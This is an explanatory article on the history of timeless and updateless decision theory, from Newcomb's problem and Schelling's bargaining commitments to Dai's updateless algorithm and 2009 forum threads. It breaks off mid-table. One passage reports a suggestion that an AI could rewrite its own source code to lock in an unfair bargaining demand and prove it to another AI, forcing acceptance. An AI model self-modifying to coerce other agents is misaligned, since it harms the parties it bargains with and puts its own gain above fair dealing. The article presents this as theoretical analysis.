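# Timeless and Updateless Decision Theory, 2009 to 2019: How the Commitment-Race Problem Arose

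## Newcomb's problem, binding commitments and decision theory before 2009

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are two related theories of rational choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer, developed them in 2009 and 2010, largely on LessWrong, an internet forum that Yudkowsky started in February 2009. Under both theories, an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its own decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Such an agent can keep a promise or stand by a threat even if nobody enforces it. But if an agent gains by binding itself before others do, every agent has a reason to bind itself early, and several may end up with positions that clash. The term "commitment race" for this situation dates from a 2019 essay.

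The main ideas behind the commitment-race problem predate the forum. Philosophers had argued since 1969 about Newcomb's problem, which involves a predictor, and Thomas Schelling had explained in the 1950s why a bargainer may gain by limiting his own options.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory studies what an agent should choose, given its beliefs and values. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each available act, the agent multiplies the value of the outcome in each possible state of the world by that state's probability, then adds the products. It picks the act with the highest total. When an act is good evidence for a state but does not help cause it, the agent must also decide which probability to use.

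Newcomb's problem is the standard example. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor with an excellent record forecasts the choice and puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone ("one-boxing") rather than both ("two-boxing"). The agent knows all this when choosing.

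| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news about outcomes. It weights each state by the probability of that state conditional on the act. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever way people choose. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Under EDT, one should therefore one-box. This holds even for a predictor only slightly better than chance. With accuracy p, one-boxing is worth more when 1,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, which means when p is above 0.5005.

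Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so the agent uses the same probability q that the box is full for both acts. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. CDT recommends two-boxing because it is worth $1,000 more for every value of q.

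Neither answer has ever won general agreement. Nozick read the first 148 letters that *Scientific American* readers sent about the puzzle and reported on them in Gardner's 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Eighty-nine readers would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. The remaining 22 proposed cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory.

Many one-boxers argued that an agent should use conditional probabilities whenever its act and the state of the world are correlated. Nozick had considered and rejected this position in his original paper because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a hereditary disease, and the gene for the disease also inclines people towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing baseball would be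 evidence that T was his father, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because a man's choice of career can't change who his father was. Anyone who recommends one-boxing therefore has to explain why the predictor's forecast differs from the father's gene, when the agent's choice causes neither. Much of the work of 2009 was an attempt to explain this.

Newcomb's problem can arise without an exotic predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two isolated players each do better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* records that Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, and David Lewis in 1979, recognised that players who are psychological twins, and know that they think alike, each face a Newcomb problem. One twin's cooperation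 is strong evidence of the other's but does not cause it, so EDT recommends cooperating and CDT recommends refusing. Gibbard and Harper's paper also set the causal and evidential theories apart as rivals.

The most common complaint against CDT is that one-boxers get rich. Its defenders reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Some of them concede that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, even though one-boxing itself remains irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes this position.

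### Parfit's hitchhiker and dynamic inconsistency

Parfit (1984) illustrated the same gap in *Reasons and Persons* with a story in which a perceptive stranger takes the place of the predictor. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver stops, and the man offers a large reward for a ride home. He has no money with him, so he can only promise to pay on arrival. His blush or tone of voice always gives him away when he lies, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him than not paying. He knows that he would break his promise, and the stranger can tell, so the man spends the night in the desert.

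Suppose, using numbers that are not Parfit's, that the ride is worth 100 to the man and the reward costs him 10. He ends with 90 if he is someone who would pay and 0 if he is not, because a driver who can read him will never offer the free ride that would be worth 100.

Parfit argued that the man cannot simply decide at the roadside to keep his word. The man knows that paying will be against his interest when the time comes, and he knows that he never acts against his interest. He cannot decide to do something that he knows he will not do. He would do better if he were the sort of person who keeps promises even when it is against his interest.

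The man's predicament is an example of dynamic inconsistency. The plan he judges best at the outset includes a step that he will judge worse when the time comes, even though his aims have not changed and he does not suffer from weakness of will. At the roadside, he can get the ride only if he is someone who will pay. Once he is home, he has already had the ride, and paying would only lose him money. Under CDT, he should then keep his money because paying cannot cause a ride that has already happened. He should also keep it under EDT, because he already knows he got the ride and paying would give him no further evidence about it. A man who follows either theory is therefore left in the desert, even though the two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem.

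A practical remedy is precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an action one might later prefer not to take. If the man could sign an enforceable contract at the roadside, the stranger would drive him home. Without a contract, he might try to change his own character. Parfit accepted the odd consequence that, under a theory of self-interest, people should sometimes acquire dispositions that lead them to act irrationally by the theory's own standard. He named one of his illustrations, in which a householder faces an armed robber, after Schelling.

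### Schelling on the power to bind oneself

Schelling was an economist who had spent five years on foreign-aid and military negotiations, beginning with the Marshall Plan. By his own account in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he had the idea of commitment as a graduate student and then continually saw it used in those negotiations. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he put the idea as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which LessWrong readers discussed in a 2009 thread.

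Schelling's simplest example is the sale of a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, but nothing holds him to it. Suppose he first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. This works only if the buyer cannot back out and the seller can see that he cannot. Schelling pointed out that the seller could try to get around the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer.

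Threats need the same device. A person who threatens to ram a car that will not give way never wants to do it, so the threat is not credible unless he can bind himself to carrying it out. A driver can do this by speeding up until he cannot stop. The other driver then has the last chance to avoid the collision, and must yield if he understands the situation.

Schelling imagined a society in which anyone can make an offer final by adding "cross my heart". If everyone also knows the other side's true limit, bargaining becomes a contest to speak first. He then had the parties bargain by letter, with each offer binding once signed. Both may now sign before either letter arrives, committing themselves to incompatible prices. No sale takes place, even though a range of prices would have suited both. Schelling also concluded, importantly for the later history, that the advantage may go to a party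 who cannot receive messages, because a commitment they have not heard about cannot deter them.

Schelling also saw forces that reduce this danger. People who recognise the risk of simultaneous commitment may hold back. When a threat has failed, or two positions have locked, both sides want to undo the damage, though they may not agree on how. And outside the imaginary society, Schelling remarked, neither persons nor nations have a simple, universal way to commit themselves. Most real commitments are ambiguous and leave some room for retreat. Agents able to bind themselves completely and at once would lose that room, and their situation would be close to the one created by the "cross my heart" rule.

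Schelling's essay strongly influenced game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces the field's revival in the 1960s partly to the essay. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two leaders of that revival, credited Schelling as the first to point out the importance of being able to make firm commitments.

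### The game of Chicken

The game of Chicken shows how the value of committing first turns into a hazard. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each must swerve or go straight. The table gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First driver goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

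A driver does better by going straight if the other swerves (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and by swerving if the other goes straight (1 rather than 0). The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither driver randomizes. In each, one driver goes straight, the other swerves, and neither would gain by changing only their own choice. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which they go straight, and the payoffs give no basis for selecting one over the other.

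In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise. Let s be the probability that the other driver swerves. Swerving then has an average payoff of 3s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 2s, and going straight has an average payoff of 4s. A driver is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives s = 1/2. So each driver swerves half the time and gets an average payoff of 2, and they crash with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Both would do better if both always swerved, but then each would be tempted to go straight.

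Now suppose the first driver locks the steering wheel straight ahead, where the second driver can see it. The second driver gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight, and so swerves. By committing visibly, the first driver gets 4, the best result in the game. If both drivers lock their wheels at the same time, before either sees the other do it, they crash and get 0 each.

This is a commitment race, a situation in which each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, so that all may commit too early. A driver who waits to look may find that the other has already locked the wheel and have to accept a payoff of 1, while a driver who locked without looking can no longer be persuaded to swerve. Suppose that two drivers who have not committed would both swerve, and that a driver who has not committed can always see whether the other has. If the chance that the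 other has already locked is r, the expected payoff is 4(1 − r) for locking blind and 3(1 − r) + r for holding back, so locking is better whenever r is below one half. The earlier choice of whether to lock has the same payoffs as Chicken. Each driver would like to be the one who commits, and the result is disastrous if both do, so moving the decision back in time does not remove the problem.

How often agents clash depends on the payoffs. Myerson analyses a game similar to Chicken in which two people may each claim an asset worth V, and a fight costs each of them c. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each claims with probability V/(V + c). With V = 99 and c = 1, each claims 99 per cent of the time, they fight in about 98 per cent of encounters, and the fighting reduces each player's expected gain to zero. Myerson's solution is a shared expectation about who should claim, which may come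 from custom, an arbitrator or a coin toss. It works only among players who recognise the same custom or arbitrator. He observes that in conflicts between nations, each side has regularly failed to understand what the other regards as just.

The ultimatum game also recurs in the later debates. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the division or refuses it, in which case both get nothing. A responder who considers only the money will accept any positive offer, but one who can visibly commit in advance to refusing anything under, say, 90 per cent can expect to be offered 90 per cent.

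### Precursors of the 2009 theories

Several writers came close to TDT or UDT before LessWrong existed. Douglas Hofstadter introduced "superrationality" in *Metamagical Themas*, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 1985. He argued that perfectly rational players in a symmetrical game should expect to reach the same conclusion, so they need only compare the outcomes in which they act alike. Such players would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

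The philosopher David Gauthier held that a rational agent should choose among whole plans and then carry out the best one. The test case was Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a person wins a fortune for sincerely intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, and receives the money before it is time to drink. Gauthier argued that if forming the intention is rational, drinking the toxin is rational too. Levy rejects this in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, arguing that the rationality of the intention does not carry over to the act. The same dispute arises over whether Parfit's hitchhiker should pay his driver once he is safely home.

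Wei Dai had been working towards his own theory on the everything-list, a mailing list he launched in January 1998 for people interested in the idea that all possible universes exist. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows that he posted there regularly on probability and choice, including "a framework for multiverse decision theory" in August 2002. In January 1999 he proposed a way of assigning probabilities to one's own experiences, in a message that Timelines Wiki lists as an apparent forerunner of UDT. The connection is firmer for his March 2006 post "proper behavior for a mathematical substructure", which he later described as "a 2006 proto-UDT". Dai also credited Hal Finney, another member of the list, with coming fairly close to some of the ideas behind TDT in a message of July 2002.

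Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* followed in May 2006. Drescher argued that an agent can sensibly act for the sake of something its act does not cause, as long as that thing would be true if the agent acted that way. He used this argument to defend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. By August 2009 he was proposing his own decision theory in the comments on LessWrong.

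## The thought experiments behind timeless and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky had mentioned TDT on LessWrong for some time before he explained it. Dai saw "little hope" that Yudkowsky would publish it soon, so on 13 August 2009 he posted his own theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A commenter complained that people kept referring to TDT as though it were real, when all the material on it was unpublished. Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky summarized TDT in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. The theory that became UDT therefore appeared slightly before TDT, although TDT was the older idea. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, had described a case in March that Dai's theory handles and TDT does not.

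### TDT and the output of a computation

The rule in Yudkowsky's summary is that an agent should choose as though it controlled the logical output of the abstract computation it carries out, including the output of every other copy or simulation of that computation. A computation is abstract in the sense that two machines multiplying the same numbers perform the same computation, however far apart they are.

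Yudkowsky built the rule on the causal graphs developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each node stands for a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. If an observer knows all the causes of two variables and has not seen any common effect of them, learning about one variable should reveal nothing about the other.

Yudkowsky's counterexample is a pair of calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Suppose an observer knows the exact physical state in which each calculator starts. On the usual reading of the graph, any remaining uncertainty about the two displays should be uncorrelated. But if the observer learns that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, they will conclude that the one on Venus does too. The observer had all the physical information but had not worked out the product. This is logical uncertainty, which means uncertainty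 about what follows from facts one already knows.

Yudkowsky therefore added a node for the result of the computation, with an arrow from it to each display. The new node behaves like an ordinary cause, so if two of three slightly unreliable calculators showed 56,088 and the third showed 56,086, an observer would treat all three displays as evidence about the true product.

An agent's decision is also the result of a computation, so the agent includes a node for it in its graph. The agent takes as given the state from which its computation starts. Its choice then carries no further news about the genes or upbringing that shaped it. For each available act, the agent cuts the arrows leading into the output node, sets the node to that act, and follows the arrows leading out to see what would happen. Writers on causal graphs call this operation "surgery". In symbols, the agent picks the act A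 with the highest value of

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | the rest of the universe)

where the sum runs over all outcomes O, U(O) is the utility of an outcome, and □→ means "if this were so, that would be so". A CDT agent can use a sum of the same form, but it performs the surgery on its physical act, whereas a TDT agent performs it on the output of the computation that produces the act.

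In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on how the agent reasons, so arrows run from the output node to both the forecast and the agent's act. Each act therefore has the same expected value as under EDT, and the agent takes one box.

TDT and EDT disagree about Nozick's would-be scholar, who chose baseball because an academic career would have been evidence that he had his father's fatal gene. Under TDT, he should become a scholar, because although the gene influences his reasoning, setting the output of that reasoning to "scholarship" doesn't make the gene any more likely. TDT treats the predictor's forecast differently because it does depend on the output. The same reasoning applies to the smoking lesion, a standard case against EDT in which a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking should smoke under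 CDT and TDT, but should abstain under EDT because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both refuse. If only one refuses, that player gets 6 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent refuses because it gains 1 whatever the other player does. A TDT agent facing an exact copy of itself knows that one computation settles both moves, so it compares 5 with 1 and cooperates. Hofstadter had assumed that perfectly rational players would all reach the same conclusion, whereas a TDT agent needs a specific reason to think the other player's move depends on the same computation. Against a program that always refuses, it should refuse too. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma among the theory's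 main results.

Parfit's hitchhiker is stranded if he follows CDT or EDT, but gets home if he follows TDT. The driver stops only if he can tell that the man will pay, so the driver's decision depends on the output of the man's reasoning. Once home, the man considers setting that output to "don't pay" and finds that the driver would then have left him in the desert. He has already seen that the driver picked him up, but the surgery changes everything that depends on the output, including things he has observed. With the figures used earlier, paying is worth 90 and keeping his money is worth 0, so he pays.

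The hitchhiker doesn't need a contract. Yudkowsky called having to precommit "an expensive retreat to second-best" and thought it showed that a theory was not reflectively consistent. A theory is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it would choose to keep it even when able to rewrite its own source code. CDT fails this test because a CDT agent that expects to meet predictors would rewrite itself to one-box, since the change would cause later predictors to fill the box. Yudkowsky thought reflective consistency was important for any artificial intelligence that can modify itself.

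Yudkowsky estimated that TDT solves 95 per cent of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. He claimed reflective consistency only for problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on the algorithm behind the decision, and a dispute in the comments about AIs built to defect soon tested that limit. He also had no general method for drawing the graph. Drawing it is easy for two calculators or two exact copies of an agent, but much harder for computations that are only loosely correlated, or for an agent that reasons about another's program without running it. Yudkowsky acknowledged these gaps, but pointed out that CDT's defenders take all their counterfactuals as given.

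### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) involves Omega, the forum's usual name for an honest and highly reliable predictor. Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid the $100 after tails, and gives the agent $10,000 only if the prediction is yes. The agent first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, when Omega explains it and reports the result.

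Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and earns nothing.

An agent that knew about the game in advance could precommit. Nesov suggested a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega's request, which would make paying $100 cheaper. But the agent learns of the game too late for this. Nesov also ruled out two other reasons to pay. The agent can't gain by building a reputation, because it will never meet Omega again. Nor can it justify paying as a way to help its counterparts in parallel universes, because the coin lands the same way in almost all of them.

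A TDT agent that has learned the coin landed tails keeps its money. The hitchhiker pays because the driver's decision depends on the output of the hitchhiker's reasoning, so he treats that decision as varying with his own. The coin toss does not depend on the output of the agent's reasoning, so the agent holds "tails" fixed whichever act it considers. Omega's prediction does depend on that output, but it affects the payoff only after heads, which now has a probability of zero. The agent therefore compares losing $100 with losing nothing.

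In a July 2009 post on problems he could not solve with TDT, Yudkowsky said that he wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed and then carry out that decision, but he had no formal way to do so. The LessWrong wiki entry *Counterfactual mugging* describes the answer under TDT as seemingly undefined. The answer depends on the graph. A TDT agent will pay if its graph includes the heads branch as something it still cares about, but drawing the graph that way already assumes that the agent should pay.

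| Case | CDT | EDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy | Refuse | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once home | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

### What reactions to the case can show

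Nesov ended by asking whether giving up the $100 is an example of winning. His readers disagreed about the answer. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from July 2009, calls the result "the biggest hornet's nest" its author had seen on the forum.

One reader who favoured paying imagined that the coin had landed heads and that Omega had refused the $10,000 because it predicted that the agent would not have paid. Anyone in that position would wish to have been the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person requires paying when the time comes. Another reader objected that the agent isn't in that position, because the coin has already landed tails and paying now cannot improve the agent's chance of getting the $10,000.

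The answers also varied with the story. One reader described a lottery in which two tickets remain and one of them will win $10,000. A friend buys a ticket on your behalf for $100, picks the wrong one, and asks for his money back. Several readers thought you should repay him. Others pointed out that you have a friendship to protect and may want him to do you similar favours in future, and that neither reason applies to Omega.

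According to a later LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky argued that most people favour paying when Omega regularly makes such offers. But in a repeated game, paying can cause Omega to offer better terms next time, so even a CDT agent may have a reason to pay. The change in people's answers is therefore weak evidence for paying in Nesov's version. Some readers raised the stakes until Omega was asking the agent to murder 15 people. One reply was that anyone who seemed to receive such an offer was more likely to have gone insane than to have really received it.

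Another reader invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose an agent expects to meet exactly one of the two, with probability p of meeting No-mega. With Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. One response was that Omega's existence is certain once it has appeared. But an agent that ignores the coin toss because it happened after the policy was set would need a reason to treat Omega's arrival differently. The case for paying therefore depends on the agent's starting probabilities, which Nesov's description does not specify.

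In a symmetrical version of Nesov's thought experiment, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, with no risk of an unlucky toss, and one that always refuses gets nothing. This supports caring about what one would have done in other circumstances. A sceptic can still reply that an agent might consistently care only about outcomes that remain possible for it. In Nesov's original version, such an agent would refuse to pay after tails and would certainly be $100 better off.

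Yudkowsky mentioned brief, informal experiments in online chat in which most respondents chose as TDT would lead one to expect. He gave no figures in his summary, so the experiments are weak evidence.

Thought experiments like these can show by simple arithmetic that two theories recommend different acts, but they cannot settle whether an agent should judge its choice by the odds before the coin toss or by what it knows afterwards. An agent that pays Omega does better by the first standard and worse by the second, and people's intuitions about which standard matters change with the wording of the story.

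### Dai's updateless algorithm

Dai started by asking what source code an artificial intelligence should have for making decisions. Its decision algorithm, S, receives an input string, X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string, Y.

If S returns Y on input X, every program that runs S on X receives Y. The choice also affects programs that run a different but logically equivalent subroutine. Dai called these effects the logical consequences of the choice. They include a predictor's forecast if the predictor runs a model of the agent.

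Dai treated the universe as a program that contains S. The agent may not know which program describes its universe, so its designer supplies a list of programs, P1, P2 and so on, that the agent cares about. Each program can run in various ways, and an execution history is a full record of one run. The designer also supplies a utility function U, which assigns a value to every combination of histories E1, E2 and so on.

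When the agent receives X, it considers every possible output. For each output Y, a subroutine that Dai called the "mathematical intuition" estimates the probability of every combination of histories if S were to return Y on that input. The agent then returns the output with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …)

where P_Y is the probability distribution for output Y, and the sum runs over all combinations of histories.

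The agent never revises the probabilities of the world programs after receiving X. The input matters because it shows which runs of S the agent's choice determines. The agent can ignore any program that does not depend on its output for X, but it never has to set that program's probability to zero. A program in which the coin landed the other way still counts if a predictor in it computes what the agent would do on input X.

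Dai tested the algorithm on counterfactual mugging by writing the game as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. His version swaps Nesov's heads and tails. With Nesov's labels, an agent that returns "give $100" on input "tails" ends with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way, so paying is better by $4,950 on average.

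Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor for this to work. Dai required only that choosing "give $100" make Omega sufficiently more likely to predict that choice. With these stakes, the agent gains by paying if its choice raises the probability of that prediction by more than one percentage point. At exactly one point, the expected gain (0.5 × $10,000 × 0.01) and the expected cost (0.5 × $100) are both $50.

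An updateless agent can still learn from experience. Dai illustrated this with an urn that contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the ball will be red, and it scores points for accuracy. Its best plan, averaged over every possible order of the balls, is to state the proportion of red balls among those remaining. It begins with 1/2, and if the first ball is red, it says 4/9 next. An agent that updated its probabilities in the ordinary way would say the same. The two kinds of agent behave differently only when an output on one input has effects in situations that the input rules out.

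Dai left two large problems open. He did not explain how the mathematical intuition would work, which would require a theory of logical uncertainty, or how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs. He also suggested that, by default, the agent should care about all mathematical structures, because the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that they all physically exist might be true. This made both problems harder, since the agent would then need intuitions about all of mathematics.

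### Drescher's alternative and the credit for the updateless idea

Dai presented his theory as a combination of ideas from the forum and a few of his own. In his summary, Yudkowsky credited both Nesov and Dai with UDT. In the discussion that followed, Nesov took up Yudkowsky's suggestion to distinguish UDT from TDT, and described UDT as choosing a whole strategy that assigns an action to each state of knowledge. He thought this idea was nearly vacuous on its own, because it achieves reflective consistency almost by definition but gives little guidance on how to choose the strategy.

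Yudkowsky replied that Dai's version makes the correct decision locally, without requiring the agent to fix a strategy from a privileged starting point. He had at first called it "Dai's decision theory", but changed this to "Nesov-Dai decision theory" because both men seemed to think that Nesov's idea was the important one. A reader of Nesov's post pointed out that in 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had already reported a version of counterfactual mugging by another philosopher, Korff.

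Drescher proposed a different approach, metacircular decision theory, in a comment that prompted Yudkowsky to write *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* in August 2009. Drescher's agent knows some facts about the universe, including itself, and can infer further facts from them. It chooses the action that implies the set of facts it most prefers. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can infer from what it knows about the predictor that if it takes only one box, that box is full. It can therefore choose to one-box without representing causes.

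Some implications, however, run in the wrong direction. In Drescher's example, someone who crosses a street only when it is clear can infer from his crossing that it is clear, but stepping out for that reason would be dangerous. Similarly, an agent that knows it always picks the best action might suppose that it picks a particular action and infer that this action must be the best. Yudkowsky's remedy was to use a causal graph, in which the state of the road is a cause of the decision to cross, not an effect.

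Dai noticed that his own theory lacked this feature. He described Yudkowsky's version as "causal" and his own as "evidential". To evaluate a strategy, Dai's agent would assume that its algorithm is logically equivalent to that strategy, then work out what follows. Dai asked what the causal approach added, given that his seemed simpler. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* quotes Nate Soares, who later developed the causal approach with Yudkowsky, as recalling that Dai still wanted an evidential method.

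### The bug in UDT1 and its repair

In February 2010, Dai described a problem with his original algorithm, which he now called UDT1. Omega has copied the agent and given one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose different options, each gets $10; otherwise, neither gets anything.

UDT1 selects the best output for the input the agent has received. The copy that sees "1" therefore compares A with B for that input, but does not choose what the algorithm will return for "2". If it thinks the other copy is equally likely to choose either option, A and B each have an expected value of $5. It might break the tie alphabetically and choose A. The other copy can reason the same way and also choose A, so both get nothing.

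Under the revised version, UDT1.1, the agent chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every observation it might make. Dai's game has four possible policies.

| Action on seeing 1 | Action on seeing 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

The tie is now between two policies that both work. Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same policy. Each then looks at its number and takes the action that the policy assigns to that number. If the tie-breaking rule selects the second row, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

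*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) set out the two versions formally. In UDT1, the mathematical intuition assigns a probability M(X, Y, E) to each input X, output Y and combination of histories E. In UDT1.1, it assigns a probability M(f, E), where f is a policy. The agent finds the policy with the highest value of Σ M(f, E) × U(E) before it uses any input, then looks up the policy's action for the input it receives.

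McAllister argued on the forum that UDT1 could also succeed in Dai's game if the agent had a suitable mathematical intuition. Nesov objected that this was cheating, because McAllister had picked an intuition that led to the answer he already believed was correct. McAllister then showed that an intuition must be a winning one if it is certain and accurate, and stays accurate when someone interferes with one copy's output. But two intuitions meet these requirements, one for each winning policy, so the requirements do not determine which one the agent should have. Nesov also doubted that an agent could justifiably be certain about the other copy's choice when the problem gave no basis for predicting that choice.

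The difficulty was not entirely new to Dai. *SSA and game theory* (Dai, 2002), posted to the everything-list in July 2002, discussed two copies of a person who each choose between two options. He concluded that the problem required game theory because the copies' decisions interact, even though they have the same preferences.

Copies with the same preferences can agree on a policy because they rank the results in the same way. Dai later asked about two agents that are identical except for their preferences. Each chooses C or D, and both get nothing if they choose the same option. If the first agent chooses C and the second chooses D, the first gets 4 and the second gets 5. If the first chooses D and the second chooses C, the first gets 5 and the second gets 4. Dai could see no principled way for them to choose between the two results. UDT1.1 coordinates the choices of an agent and its copies,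 but it does not specify how different agents should divide a gain.

### Making every commitment at once

An agent that chooses its policy using its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything, acts as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make. As LessWrong's account of UDT points out, the agent doesn't have to think of these commitments beforehand. When Omega appears without warning, an updateless agent works out which policy would have been best from the start and follows it. It pays just as it would have under Nesov's $1,000 contract, without having signed one.

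Updatelessness removes some of the practical limits on commitment that Schelling described, because an updateless agent doesn't need a bet with a third party or any other binding device, or time to set one up. But to benefit from its commitments, it still needs others to know about them. The buyer in Schelling's house sale could show the seller his bet, while an updateless agent must rely on others to predict its behaviour or read its source code.

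Chicken shows why this matters. Suppose an updateless driver expects that most opponents can predict its policy. These opponents will lock their steering wheels if they predict that it will swerve on seeing a locked wheel, and will swerve if they predict that it will go straight regardless. But a fraction e of drivers lock their wheels whatever they predict. With the payoffs used earlier, swerving when the other wheel is locked is worth 1, because every opponent locks. Always going straight is worth 4(1 − e), because everyone except the fraction e swerves. Going straight is therefore better whenever e is less than three quarters.

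An updateless driver with such a prior will keep going straight even when it sees that the other driver has locked the wheel. Swerving then would raise its payoff from 0 to 1, but a policy of swerving would have encouraged other drivers to lock their wheels. If both drivers choose their policies in this way, each keeps going straight to deter the other from committing, and they crash.

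## Forum threads of 2009 in which the commitment problem appears

In the summer of 2009, LessWrong contributors described much of what leads to such a crash while discussing three posts. Yudkowsky had posted *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* by 20 July, a post about Schelling appeared by the end of the month, and Dai published his own theory on 13 August. The plainest account of the problem is in the comments on the Schelling post, where contributors discussed how one AI might force an unfair bargain on another.

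### The July thread on Schelling

Vladimir Slepnev, who posted as "cousin_it", wrote *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* (2009) to recommend the book. He opened with a story about two people who parachute separately into unknown mountains and have to find each other. Each has a map and a radio. One announces that his radio can transmit but not receive, gives his position and sits down to wait. His partner, who can't argue with him, spends two days climbing to the meeting place and learns afterwards that the other man broke the radio on purpose.

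One reader asked what would happen if both people had read Schelling. Others replied that the game would then be equivalent to Chicken, and that in one equilibrium each person breaks his radio with some probability. Another reader compared the broken radio to a driver ripping out his steering wheel. Someone added that this helps the driver who does it first, but that the second driver to do it is in a very different position.

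A sceptic doubted that the trick would work, because the partner can't check over the radio that the receiver is broken and so has no reason to believe it. The first man might as well pretend. Dai saw that an AI might be able to supply the missing proof. Suppose one AI can prove its source code to another, and the other can't credibly deny having received the proof. Dai argued that the first AI should rewrite itself to insist on an unfair agreement in its own favour, then prove that it has done so. If it does this first, the other AI has no choice but to accept. He raised this as a possible problem for Slepnev's "Freaky Fairness" result, under which programs that know each other's code can turn any game into a cooperative one.

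Dai gave no figures, but a $10 split illustrates his argument. Two AIs, A and B, each demand a sum. If the demands total $10 or less, each gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. If neither AI has made a commitment, each demands $5. If A rewrites itself to demand $9 and proves it to B, B can demand $1 and get it, or demand more and get nothing. Under CDT, B should demand $1. The table gives A's payoff, then B's.

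| | B waits | B locks in $9 |
|---|---|---|
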